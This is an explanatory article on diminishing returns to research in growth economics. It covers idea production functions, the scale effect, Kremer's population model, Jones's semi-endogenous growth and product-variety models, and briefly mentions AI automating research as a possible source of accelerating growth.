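# Diminishing returns to research and whether productivity growth can accelerate with scale

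## How research turns into growth, and what acceleration would require

Diminishing returns to research mean that each further proportional gain in technology tends to take more research effort than the one before. They matter to the theory of economic growth because in some models from the 1980s and later, a larger economy with more researchers and more accumulated knowledge grows ever faster. Growth in the richest countries has looked rather different. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year for about 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *Paul Romer* (2019), while the resources going into research have risen enormously. Economists have argued for decades over whether growth could still accelerate, and they disagree largely about the size of two exponents in one equation. The prospect of software that does research has lately given the debate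 some urgency.

### Measuring technology

Growth theorists write A for the level of technology. Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians infer it by calculating total factor productivity (TFP), the ratio of an economy's output to its combined input of labour and capital. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the output of private businesses outside farming rose 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input rose 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, a cost-weighted increase of 1.7 percent in combined input. TFP growth is the part of output growth that the extra input does not account for, which was 0.8 percent after rounding. TFP grew by an average of 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, a pace at which it takes about 70 years to double.

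Because TFP is a leftover, it reflects more than inventions. It also includes efficiency gains, returns to scale and the movement of resources from one use to another, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) adds that the result depends on how statisticians measure education, or divide income between labour and capital. If part of the measured gain came from workers moving to better-run firms, crediting all of it to research would overstate what research achieved. TFP is still the usual stand-in for A across a whole economy, but for a single technology economists can use a more concrete measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

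### Why ideas differ from machines

Technology gets its own letter because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a chip design. A firm can double its output of chips by building a second identical factory and staffing it with identical workers, without inventing the chip again. Doubling the machines, materials and workers doubles output with the same stock of knowledge. If the design improves too, output more than doubles. Physical inputs and ideas taken together therefore have what economists call increasing returns to scale.

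A new computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program could do so for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

The factory argument concerns the production of goods with existing knowledge, so it doesn't show that growth must speed up with scale. That also depends on how much work the next piece of knowledge will take, which needs a separate equation.

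### The idea production function

The standard form is

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of technology, for example 1 or 2 percent a year. S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant that fixes the units. Erdil and colleagues call this equation the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, but "idea production function" is more descriptive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure S as the number of researchers that research and development spending could hire, which they calculate by dividing that spending by the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by S, or the proportional gain in technology per unit of effort.

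Bloom and colleagues define an idea in proportional terms, as a constant percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Many papers instead describe the absolute gain in A and write φ for 1 − β, which can easily confuse readers who move between the two conventions. If β is 0.2, for example, φ is 0.8. When technology doubles, a researcher then adds about 1.74 times as much to A as before, because they can build on earlier discoveries, but this addition is 13 percent smaller as a share of the doubled total. The absolute gain per researcher also falls as technology advances only if φ is negative, meaning β is above 1.

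### Three kinds of diminishing returns

Arguments about growth and research often run together three effects that all go by the name of diminishing returns.

The duplication exponent λ describes crowding. If twice as many researchers work this year, some will pursue the same result, and progress may be less than twice as fast. With λ = 0.75, it is about 1.7 times as fast. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless set λ to 1 in their main calculations, mainly because dividing research spending by the wage already corrects for talent: a less able recruit earns less and so counts as less than a full researcher. They also expect less crowding when effort builds up over decades rather than within a single year, and they note that the literature has no agreed value. This seems reasonable for the slow build-up of the past. But effort would rise quickly during an acceleration, and crowding could then slow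 progress more than the historical record suggests.

The difficulty exponent β measures how accumulated knowledge affects the difficulty of making new discoveries, regardless of how many people are doing research. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Earlier discoveries can also help later ones, and β reflects the net effect. When β is above 0, research productivity falls as A rises.

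Diminishing returns to capital arise in the production of goods. If a firm gives its workers more and more machines of the same design, each new machine adds less output than the last. If output rises with the cube root of capital, for example, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent. A country that relied on capital alone would have to reinvest a growing share of its output to maintain its growth rate, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, and the required share would eventually exceed 100 percent. Better technology can offset this, which is why the values of λ and β matter so much.

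### Growth with a fixed research effort

Suppose first that S never changes. The growth rate then depends on A alone, and each doubling of technology multiplies it by 2^(−β).

If β is above 0, growth slows. If β is 1, for example, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles. Technology still gains the same absolute amount every year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of the total. If β is 0, the growth rate stays constant, as Romer assumed in 1990. If β is below 0, each advance makes the next proportional gain easier, and growth accelerates even without more researchers.

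*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that help to improve AI, describes the same regimes as fizzling out, exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration. In this scheme, constant effort produces steady growth only at one exact value of the exponent.

### Growth when technology enlarges the research effort

Better technology can itself increase S, but only if it adds researchers, which it might do by feeding a larger population or by providing machines that do research. Higher output alone is not enough. Suppose a country with a constant population always spends 3 percent of its output on research. As technology improves, the research budget grows, but wages grow too, so the budget hires the same number of researchers. (In the algebra in Bloom and colleagues, research effort is proportional to the labour force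 for a given research share.) *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out the machine version in its simplest form. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers and the stock of computers is fixed, software that runs twice as efficiently supplies twice as much research labour.

So let S rise in proportion to A. Replacing S with a constant times A in the equation gives

growth of A = constant · A^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ − β)

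The growth rate rises as technology advances if λ exceeds β, holds steady if they are equal, and falls if β exceeds λ. The return to research, r, is λ/β, so growth accelerates only if r is above 1. In the φ notation, this condition is λ/(1 − φ) > 1, or φ + λ > 1.

When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this to explain the threshold at r = 1. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles technology, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is below 1, each doubling of effort yields too little technology to supply the next. Because r is the long-run ratio of technology growth to research effort growth, economists can estimate it from those two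 growth rates without knowing λ and β separately. If they assume a lower λ, the same data imply a proportionally lower β, and r does not change.

Two cases show how much the exponents matter. In both, λ = 1, growth starts at 2 percent a year, research effort and research productivity start at 1, and effort doubles whenever technology does. β is 3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, close to what Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole US economy and for computer chips, respectively.

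| Doublings of A | Research effort | Research productivity, β = 3 | Growth rate, β = 3 | Research productivity, β = 0.2 | Growth rate, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 0.5% | 0.87 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/64 | 0.13% | 0.76 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/512 | 0.03% | 0.66 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 1/4,096 | 0.008% | 0.57 | 18.4% |

With β = 3, r is one third. Each time technology doubles, research productivity falls to an eighth of its previous level while research effort doubles, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was. The first three doublings take 75, 300 and 1,200 years. With β = 0.2, r is 5. Research productivity falls by only 13 percent per doubling, so twice the effort raises the growth rate by 74 percent, and successive doublings take about 27, 15, 9 and 5 years.

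Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second, research productivity falls at every doubling, even as growth climbs from 2 percent a year to 18. Falling research productivity therefore cannot by itself rule out acceleration, which depends on whether technology can enlarge the research effort faster than research productivity falls.

### Limits of the simple condition

In the β = 0.2 case, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take only 62.5 years, at which point the equation makes technology infinite. Growth theorists call such a path a growth explosion, but hardly anyone takes the end point literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. The serious claim is that a curve of this shape could fit events better than an exponential for a while, until some limit missing from the equation takes over. Ord also shows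 that technology becomes infinite only if improvements feed back without delay. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth can still outrun any exponential, but technology stays finite at every date, so acceleration is a weaker and more plausible claim than explosion.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the units of A. The low β for chips is based on transistor counts, and doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip researchers. If research effort rises only as A^η, the condition for acceleration becomes λη > β, which is how Tadepalli writes it for the efficiency of AI software. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, growth slows even when β is only 0.2. An r above 1 for a technology is therefore not evidence of acceleration until someone shows how progress in that technology feeds back into research on it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023)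 works out a case where the threshold is lower because extra output also pays for more machines.

Finally, the equation treats β as a constant, and Jones sees no obvious reason why it should be one. Research in a field might get easier for a while and then abruptly harder, just as a diamond mine can have rich veins among poor ones and holds only so many diamonds. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by describing growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a time and then fails. One of their examples is software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, which no amount of research can improve by more than a factor of two.

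## 1986–1993: Models in which a larger economy grows faster

In the growth model that most economists used in the early 1980s, diminishing returns to capital slow growth in output per person toward zero unless technology improves for reasons the model doesn't explain. From 1986, several economists modeled technological progress as something firms pay for, and found that a larger economy would then tend to grow faster. Much of the later work on diminishing returns to research is an attempt to refute or revise this result.

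### Knowledge as a form of capital

*Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer 1986) treats knowledge as a kind of capital that firms acquire by giving up some output to do research. No firm can keep its discoveries entirely secret, so others benefit too. A single firm gets diminishing returns from its own knowledge, but the economy as a whole gets increasing returns. For example, if output rises with knowledge to the power of 1.5, doubling every firm's knowledge multiplies output by about 2.8.

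Research has diminishing returns in this model. A fixed budget buys a smaller proportional gain as knowledge accumulates, and knowledge cannot grow faster than a maximum rate, however much firms spend. Romer illustrates the maximum rate with fusion power. Spending less than 1 percent of national output a year might be enough to develop it over two decades, but it probably could not be developed by next year at any budget.

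Growth can still speed up, even with a constant population. Doubling knowledge doubles the research spending needed for the same proportional gain, but it also raises output 2.8 times, so the economy can fund more research than it needs to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. In one of Romer's worked examples, growth rises continually towards a ceiling. If knowledge can grow by at most 2 percent a year, output growth approaches 3 percent.

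This depends on research using goods rather than people, since rising wages can stop a bigger budget from hiring more scientists. Romer raised the possibility that Newton and Darwin had found the best ideas and left lesser ones to their successors, but only as an implausible consequence of the opposite assumption.

Romer also offered evidence that growth had been rising for centuries. In the Netherlands, the most productive economy of the eighteenth century, output per hour fell by 0.07 percent a year from 1700 to 1785. In Britain, which then took the lead, it grew by 0.5 percent a year until 1820 and by 1.4 percent a year from then until 1890. In the United States it grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1890 to 1979. For eleven countries, Romer estimated the chance that the later of two randomly chosen decades had the faster growth in output per person. The estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.81,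 and in five countries the upward trend was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The US estimate was 0.68, but it drops to 0.56 for the decades since 1870, a figure that chance could easily produce. The trend therefore depends heavily on the years before and during industrialisation. Growth clearly accelerated then, but the estimates are weak evidence that growth in the leading economy was still accelerating in the twentieth century.

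### Double the researchers, double the growth rate

Four years later, Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a model in which research does need people. A firm hires skilled workers to design a new type of machine, patents the design, and recovers the cost by selling the machine at a monopoly price. The patent stops competitors from making the machine but not from studying it, so every design adds to the knowledge that all researchers can use for free. Technology then follows

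growth of A = δ · H

where H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is a constant. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. As designs accumulate, each researcher produces more new ones, by exactly enough to keep the proportional gain constant.

Romer acknowledged how much depended on the choice of β, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If old designs helped new research less than proportionally, skilled workers would move from research into manufacturing, and growth would slow. Romer considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out. He saw no sign of this in recent history, and most of the later dispute is about whether that judgment was right.

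Two other models of the period make the same prediction through a different mechanism. Grossman and Helpman's *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989, published as a journal article in 1991) describes an economy where firms race to develop the next version of each product, and the winner takes the market until another firm improves on it. Growth equals the rate at which firms improve each product multiplied by the (logarithmic) size of each improvement. If each version is 10 percent better than the last and a new one arrives every five years on average, growth is about 1.9 percent a year. Twice as many researchers would produce a new version every two and a half years and raise growth to 3.8 percent. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's model, published in 1992, a successful project improves all products at once.

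In Grossman and Helpman's model, the thousandth step up the ladder takes no more research labour than the first, which amounts to assuming β = 0. The ladder metaphor doesn't require this assumption, since the rungs could just as easily get further apart.

These models all predict that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, which economists call the scale effect. A constant research workforce gives steady exponential growth, and a growing one gives accelerating growth. If growth starts at 2 percent and the number of researchers rises by 3 percent a year, growth should approach 9 percent after half a century. Post-war data soon cast serious doubt on the scale effect.

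Romer measured scale by the number of skilled people, not total population, so the model does not imply that the most populous countries grow fastest. If there are too few skilled people, all of them work in production and technology does not advance. Above that threshold, doubling the skilled population more than doubles the number who do research. Researchers can also use foreign discoveries, so Romer expected countries to grow faster when they joined the world market.

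### Kremer's million years of population growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) argued that the scale effect fits the facts rather well over a long enough period, although growth theorists mostly regarded it as an embarrassment.

The argument starts with a society that farms a fixed amount of land. Output per person is A · N^(−b), where N is the population and b is land's share of output, for which Kremer regards one third as a generous estimate. More people on the same land means less for each of them. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer supposes that population grows when income is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below. Any improvement in technology therefore ends up as more people instead of richer ones, and population settles at

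N = constant · A^(1/b)

With b = 1/3, doubling technology, A, lets the land support eight times as many people at the same income. Kremer assumes that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of A is proportional to population, N. Because population grows 1/b times as fast as technology, the growth rate of population is also proportional to N.

In hyperbolic growth of this kind, the growth rate doubles whenever the level does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and concluded, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

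Kremer tested the prediction by comparing population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods, beginning in one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. If technology had progressed independently of population, there should have been no relationship. Starting the series in 200 BC barely changed the result, and using three other sets of population estimates gave increases of between 0.50 and 0.82 percentage points per billion people.

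The fitted coefficient implies that population would take 191 years to grow from half a billion to one billion, another 95 to reach two billion and another 48 to reach four billion. In Kremer's data, these doublings took roughly 250, 113 and 43 years.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

A correlation over time could arise for other reasons, so Kremer looked for separate societies to compare. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges between several regions, whose inhabitants then had almost no contact until about 1500. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

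| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Density implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not calculated |

By 1500 the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

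This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and the larger ones probably had other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the numbers less well than the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. Matching the Old World requires population to raise growth about six times as strongly as in the regression on world data. Kremer attributes these gaps partly to poor estimates of the starting population and to differences in land quality.

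### How much diminishing returns the feedback could survive

So far β has been 0. Charles Jones had already proposed, in a 1992 draft, that earlier discoveries might help later research less than Romer assumed, and Kremer checked what that would do to the argument. With the general idea production function, and people in place of researchers, technology follows

growth of A = constant · N^λ · A^(−β)

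In the Malthusian economy A is proportional to N^b. Substituting this, and using the fact that population grows 1/b times as fast as technology, gives

growth of N = constant · N^(λ − bβ)

Population growth accelerates if λ is greater than bβ. With λ = 1 and b = 1/3, this holds for any β below 3. If β is 1, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59 percent instead of 100 percent. When Kremer also allows for capital, land's share might be only a tenth, in which case growth would accelerate for any β below 10.

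Growth can still accelerate because a modest improvement in technology fed many more people. When A doubles, population rises eightfold, so research productivity would have to fall to an eighth of its former level to cancel the effect. Growth accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is above one third. The threshold would be 1 if research effort only doubled along with technology. Evidence that population growth accelerated in the past is therefore compatible with ideas getting considerably harder to find.

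Kremer estimated the combined exponent λ − bβ directly and got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and the end date. Many pairs of λ and β would fit these estimates. To estimate the two separately, Kremer also assumed that modern technology grows at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent, which gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, or a return to research of 2.

There is some reason to doubt these values. A λ above 1 means that each person becomes more inventive as population grows. Kremer mentions dense cities, specialisation and larger markets as possible reasons, but duplicated research would lower λ. Something besides population, such as better rewards for inventors, may also have raised the rate of invention, in which case the regression overstates the effect of population. The calculation also measures growth in research effort by population growth. The number of researchers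 rose much faster than population in the twentieth century, so using it instead would give a lower return.

Kremer ruled out one rival explanation, in which population plays no part and technology accelerates only because existing knowledge helps produce more. To match the historical curve, β would have to be about −3, so that each doubling of technology made its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

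### Why richer people broke the pattern

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, income per person never rises, because population immediately grows enough to absorb every gain. In the fuller version, population takes time to respond and can grow only so fast. As technological progress speeds up, it eventually exceeds that limit, and income per person starts to rise.

For most of history, a higher income meant more surviving children, but beyond a certain level it has meant fewer. Economists' explanations include that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and that parents invest more in each child's education. In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and was 1.8 percent in the 1980s, when the regression line implied between 2.3 and 2.8 percent. Because of this fall in birth rates, the last stage of what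 demographers call the demographic transition, better technology no longer led to more potential inventors.

If β is 0, a stable population still produces steady growth. If β is above 0, technology can grow in the long run only λ/β times as fast as population, and its growth fades if population stops growing. Growth may speed up for a while before it fades, because the large generations born before the transition are still adding to the number of inventors.

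The same equation can produce millennia of acceleration followed by a long period of steady growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses this to reconcile 10,000 years of accelerating world output with about 150 years of constant growth in output per person in the richest countries. Acceleration could resume if something other than births, such as machines that do research, increased research effort as technology improved.

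### A smooth curve or a few steps?

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, revisited Kremer's idea with better statistics. The model describes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since at least 10,000 BC. Growth depends on current output and random shocks, so the fitted equation yields a range of possible futures instead of one curve. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of them, with a median date of 2047. A new version, Roodman (2026), gives the same median date.

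Roodman calls the prediction implausible but doesn't think this invalidates the approach. When the model also includes natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear and explosive growth can end in collapse. More broadly, Roodman concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

The model's predicted ranges are too wide. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range, where only about a fifth should. The historical figures are smoother than the model predicts, possibly because scholars drew many of the early ones as smooth lines between a few guesses.

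In a 2020 essay on whether economic history points toward a singularity, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that estimates of growth before the industrial revolution are too unreliable to establish a long-run trend. He thought they could equally reflect a few separate periods, each with its own roughly steady growth rate, with growth jumping when farming or industry arrived.

The datasets share much of their source material. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who had to rely on archaeology and anthropology for everything before 200 BC. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population numbers to build a series for world output. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human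 history* (2023). Two analyses may therefore find the same ancient trend because they use the same guesses.

Kremer's table allows a rough check. The right-hand column below shows what the regression line implies for the population at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.00–0.02% |
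| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.02–0.09% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09–0.14% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.14–0.22% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.22–0.47% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 0.47–0.85% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% | 0.85–1.58% |

Growth stays within the implied range from 1500 to 1960, but never before then. Population grew at about 0.06 percent a year both between 5000 and 1000 BC and between AD 1 and 1500, even though there were many times more people in the later period. That looks more like one farming regime with ups and downs than a continuous acceleration. Growth before farming was far slower, below 0.001 percent a year, so a large increase must have happened at some point, but the figures don't show that it was gradual.

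Kremer anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors in the population estimates should hide the relationship rather than create it, and that although the early growth rates may be wrong by a large factor, they were certainly tiny. This is a fair defence of the regression as a whole, but it also means that the ancient figures have little influence on the result. The high correlation comes mainly from the last few centuries, and one alternative dataset that puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, twelve times the atlas's figure of 7 million, yields almost the same coefficient.

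Kremer's tests for sudden breaks are also inconclusive. They show no clear break at the industrial revolution over the full period, but they do show one at 1800 if the data stop in 1960. Kremer prefers a continuous account partly because theories with separate regimes rarely predict when one regime will give way to the next. This makes those theories less useful for forecasting, but it doesn't make them wrong about the past.

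Even a perfect hyperbolic fit to data up to 1950 would not show how the economy grows afterward. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a reply that accepts much of the historical picture, points out that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent with both the past acceleration and the lack of any increase in growth since 1880. The change was that extra output stopped leading to a larger population. Roodman's equation contains only total output, so it cannot represent that change, and its median date of 2047 in effect assumes that extra output still increases population.

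## 1995–1999: The post-war data contradict the scale effect

If doubling the number of researchers doubled the growth rate, rich countries should have grown far faster in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, yet its TFP growth showed no upward trend. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) used this comparison to reject the models of Romer, of Grossman and Helpman, and of Aghion and Howitt. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) revised Romer's model to fit the evidence. Growth theorists largely accepted that the scale effect had failed in the rich countries but disagreed about what should replace it.

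### Five times the researchers, no faster growth

Under Romer's equation, if US TFP growth had been 1 percent in 1950, the fivefold increase in researchers should have raised it to about 5 percent by the late 1980s. Jones found similar mismatches abroad. The number of scientists and engineers in research in Japan rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, but TFP growth fell. Research employment also rose strongly in France and Germany, but TFP growth fell in France and had no clear trend in Germany.

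The data contradict the models even if growth in one country depends on research in all four, as it might because ideas cross borders, since research grew in all four. It is also hard to think of a force that could have held growth down, because it would have had to strengthen exponentially for decades, at about the right pace to cancel the exponential rise in research.

Jones also tested the broader claim that a lasting change in investment, schooling or trade can permanently change the growth rate. If an economist in 1929 had fitted a constant growth rate to US output per person since 1880 and used it to forecast 1987, the forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high. Output per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987.

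Many supposed causes of growth changed a great deal in the post-war decades. The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in durable equipment rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of output in the US and from 3.4 to 9.8 percent in Japan. The AK models of the time assume that capital, broadly defined, has no diminishing returns. Under that assumption, the extra investment should have raised growth permanently. Jones estimated that a lasting rise in the investment rate speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most. If a country permanently invests an extra 1 percent of its output in equipment, output per person ends up about 1.2 percent higher but grows at its old rate.

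Average US growth was only 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.69 points lower to 1.88 points higher. The data therefore can't rule out that the underlying growth rate doubled, though they do rule out anything like a fivefold increase.

In some other countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, growth rose after 1945 but then declined. Jones attributes this pattern to reconstruction, since new capital earns an unusually high return where war has destroyed much of the old capital.

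### Steady growth from a growing research effort

Jones kept Romer's account of firms that do research for profit, but dropped the assumption that β is 0. In the idea production function, growth is then steady only if S^λ · A^(−β) stays constant. S^λ grows λ times as fast as research effort, and A^β grows β times as fast as technology. These two rates have to be equal for the effects to cancel, so

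λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

and therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year produces technology growth of 2 percent a year. An economy that starts at a different rate moves toward 2 percent. If technology were growing by 3 percent, research productivity would fall by 6 percent a year, faster than effort rises, and growth would slow. At 1 percent, research productivity would fall by only 2 percent a year, so growth would pick up.

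Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It comes from research that firms choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce can grow, which the model takes as given. The formula accounts for Jones's data, in which the number of researchers rose exponentially while TFP growth stayed flat.

The research workforce can outgrow the population only while a rising share of people become researchers. According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75 percent, which added about 2.6 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort. The share can keep rising for a long time from so low a base, but it can't exceed 100 percent, so in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population.

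Past growth may therefore have come largely from changes that cannot continue indefinitely. Ha and Howitt (2006) point out in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that, in Jones's 2002 model, about 80 percent of US growth in the second half of the twentieth century came from temporary factors, such as rising education and a rising research share. On this view, the long stability of US growth is weak evidence that it will continue at the same rate.

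The formula had precedents. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, in which workers learn by doing, has an analogous result, and Jones (1998), in *Growth*, lists similar models by Edmund Phelps, William Nordhaus and Kenneth Judd. Paul Segerstrom's 1998 model closely resembles Jones's. In it, firms race to improve products, as in Grossman and Helpman's quality ladder, but each improvement makes the next one harder, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of improvement. Samuel Kortum had reached the same result in 1997 by treating research as a search for better techniques.

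### What a research subsidy would do

Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 2, that 1 percent of workers do research, and that the workforce grows by 2 percent a year. Technology then grows by 1 percent a year. The government introduces a permanent subsidy that immediately doubles the research share to 2 percent.

| Years after the subsidy starts | Growth of technology | Technology compared with no subsidy |
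|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
| 20 | 1.5% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.2% | 28% higher |
| 100 | 1.1% | 37% higher |
| Long run | 1.0% | 41% higher |

Growth doubles at first because twice as many people are doing research. Technology then advances faster than it otherwise would, which lowers research productivity until growth is back at 1 percent. Doubling research effort multiplies the eventual level of technology by 2^(λ/β), or 1.41. Output per worker ends up about 40 percent higher rather than 41, because the share of workers producing goods falls from 99 to 98 percent.

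In Romer's 1990 model, with a constant workforce and the same initial growth rate, a subsidy that doubled research would raise growth from 1 to 2 percent forever. After a century, technology would be about 2.7 times as high as without the subsidy, and the gap would keep widening. In Jones's version, the subsidy would not change the long-run growth rate, but it would raise income by 40 percent, a gain large enough to give a government good reason to subsidise research.

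A larger population has a similar effect. If the population doubled while the research share stayed the same, technology would eventually be 41 percent higher, but it would grow no faster. Growth could keep accelerating only if research effort grew at an ever-higher rate. Jones notes that policy could still affect long-run growth by changing how many children people have.

### Research spread over more products

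Many growth theorists found it hard to accept that policy could not change long-run growth, or that growth would fade without a rising population. In 1998 and 1999, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Aghion and Howitt offered another explanation of Jones's data, in which ideas need not get harder to find.

In their models, firms can either improve an existing product or introduce a new one. A larger population contains more people who could enter an industry with a new product, so the number of products rises with population. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, so each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Someone who looked only at the totals would see twice as much research but no faster growth, and might conclude that each researcher had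 become half as productive at improving a product.

In its simplest form the argument replaces Romer's equation with

growth of A = δ · S/B

where A is now the average productivity of a product line and B is the number of product lines. If B is proportional to population, then S/B depends only on the share of people who do research, and so does growth. A subsidy that doubles this share permanently doubles growth, as in Romer's model. Growth also continues with a constant population. A larger population is still better off, because consumers benefit from a wider variety of goods.

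These models can allow for technology becoming more complex. Ha and Howitt explain that each innovation may require more spending as technology advances, but that productivity growth also gives researchers more equipment and makes them more efficient. If these effects cancel, an economy can sustain growth by spending a constant share of its output on research. This is a stronger claim than the argument about products, because it requires better technology to make research easier by as much as the added complexity makes it harder.

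Both explanations imply that a larger population does not permanently raise growth, but their predictions differ if research effort grows while population does not. A one-off doubling of research effort would raise growth only temporarily in the semi-endogenous model, but would permanently double it in the product-variety models unless the number of products also rose. If technology could then increase research effort further, growth in the product-variety models would accelerate. Using the product-variety explanation to avoid diminishing returns therefore removes the main reason to doubt that growth could accelerate.

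### The need for exact values

Jones replied that the product-variety models work only if two exponents have exact values. The first is κ, where the number of products is proportional to L^κ and L is population. The models assume that κ is 1. The second is β, which they assume is 0 within each product line. The table shows how growth changes when κ differs slightly from 1 and β remains 0.

| κ | Researchers per product when population doubles | Productivity growth within each product line |
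|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% more | keeps rising as population grows |
| 1 | no change | constant |
| 1.1 | 7% fewer | fades toward zero |

If κ is below 1, the scale effect returns and the models again conflict with the post-war data. If κ is above 1, research per product dwindles, and the only remaining growth comes from the increasing variety of products, which depends on population growth. The models also require β to be exactly 0, because if it is above 0, long-run growth depends on population growth, as in the semi-endogenous model. Jones later called these two requirements a "double knife-edge".

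There is no obvious reason why either exponent should have exactly the required value. But if κ differed only slightly from that value, it would make little difference for a long time. A population growing by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to double, and with κ = 0.9 that doubling would raise growth from 2 percent to only 2.14 percent, a change too small for economists to detect in the data. Jones accepts that the product-variety models would describe growth well if both exponents were close to the required values.

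Semi-endogenous growth is less sensitive to the exponents, since any β above 0 works. But growth stays steady forever only if population grows exponentially forever, which is a demanding assumption.

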